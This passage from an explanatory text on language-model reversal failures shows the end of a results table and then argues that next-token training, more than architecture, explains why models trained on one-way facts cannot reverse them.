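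| Inferences written by a language model (Lampinen and colleagues) | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Near 0% | Nearly perfect |
| Repetition examples (Ma and colleagues) | A model with 1 billion parameters | Near 0% | Up to 50% |

The main cause of this gap is therefore the training objective, which rewards predictions only in the order the text uses. The data determine how often this matters. This explanation fits the flat results across GPT-3 sizes, where every model trained on the same one-way facts. It also suggests why recent models do better on well-known facts, which a large corpus is likely to state in both orders. The architecture account is strongest in its claim about the objective, and "architectural" is the wrong word for this gap if it refers to the layers and attention.

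The network's design still has some influence. Wang and Sun changed how a network represents people, which let it reverse facts it had seen in only one order, without added repetition examples or reversed copies of those facts. A standard transformer can store a fact in both directions, but next-token training usually doesn't connect them, so most facts have to appear in both orders in the training data.
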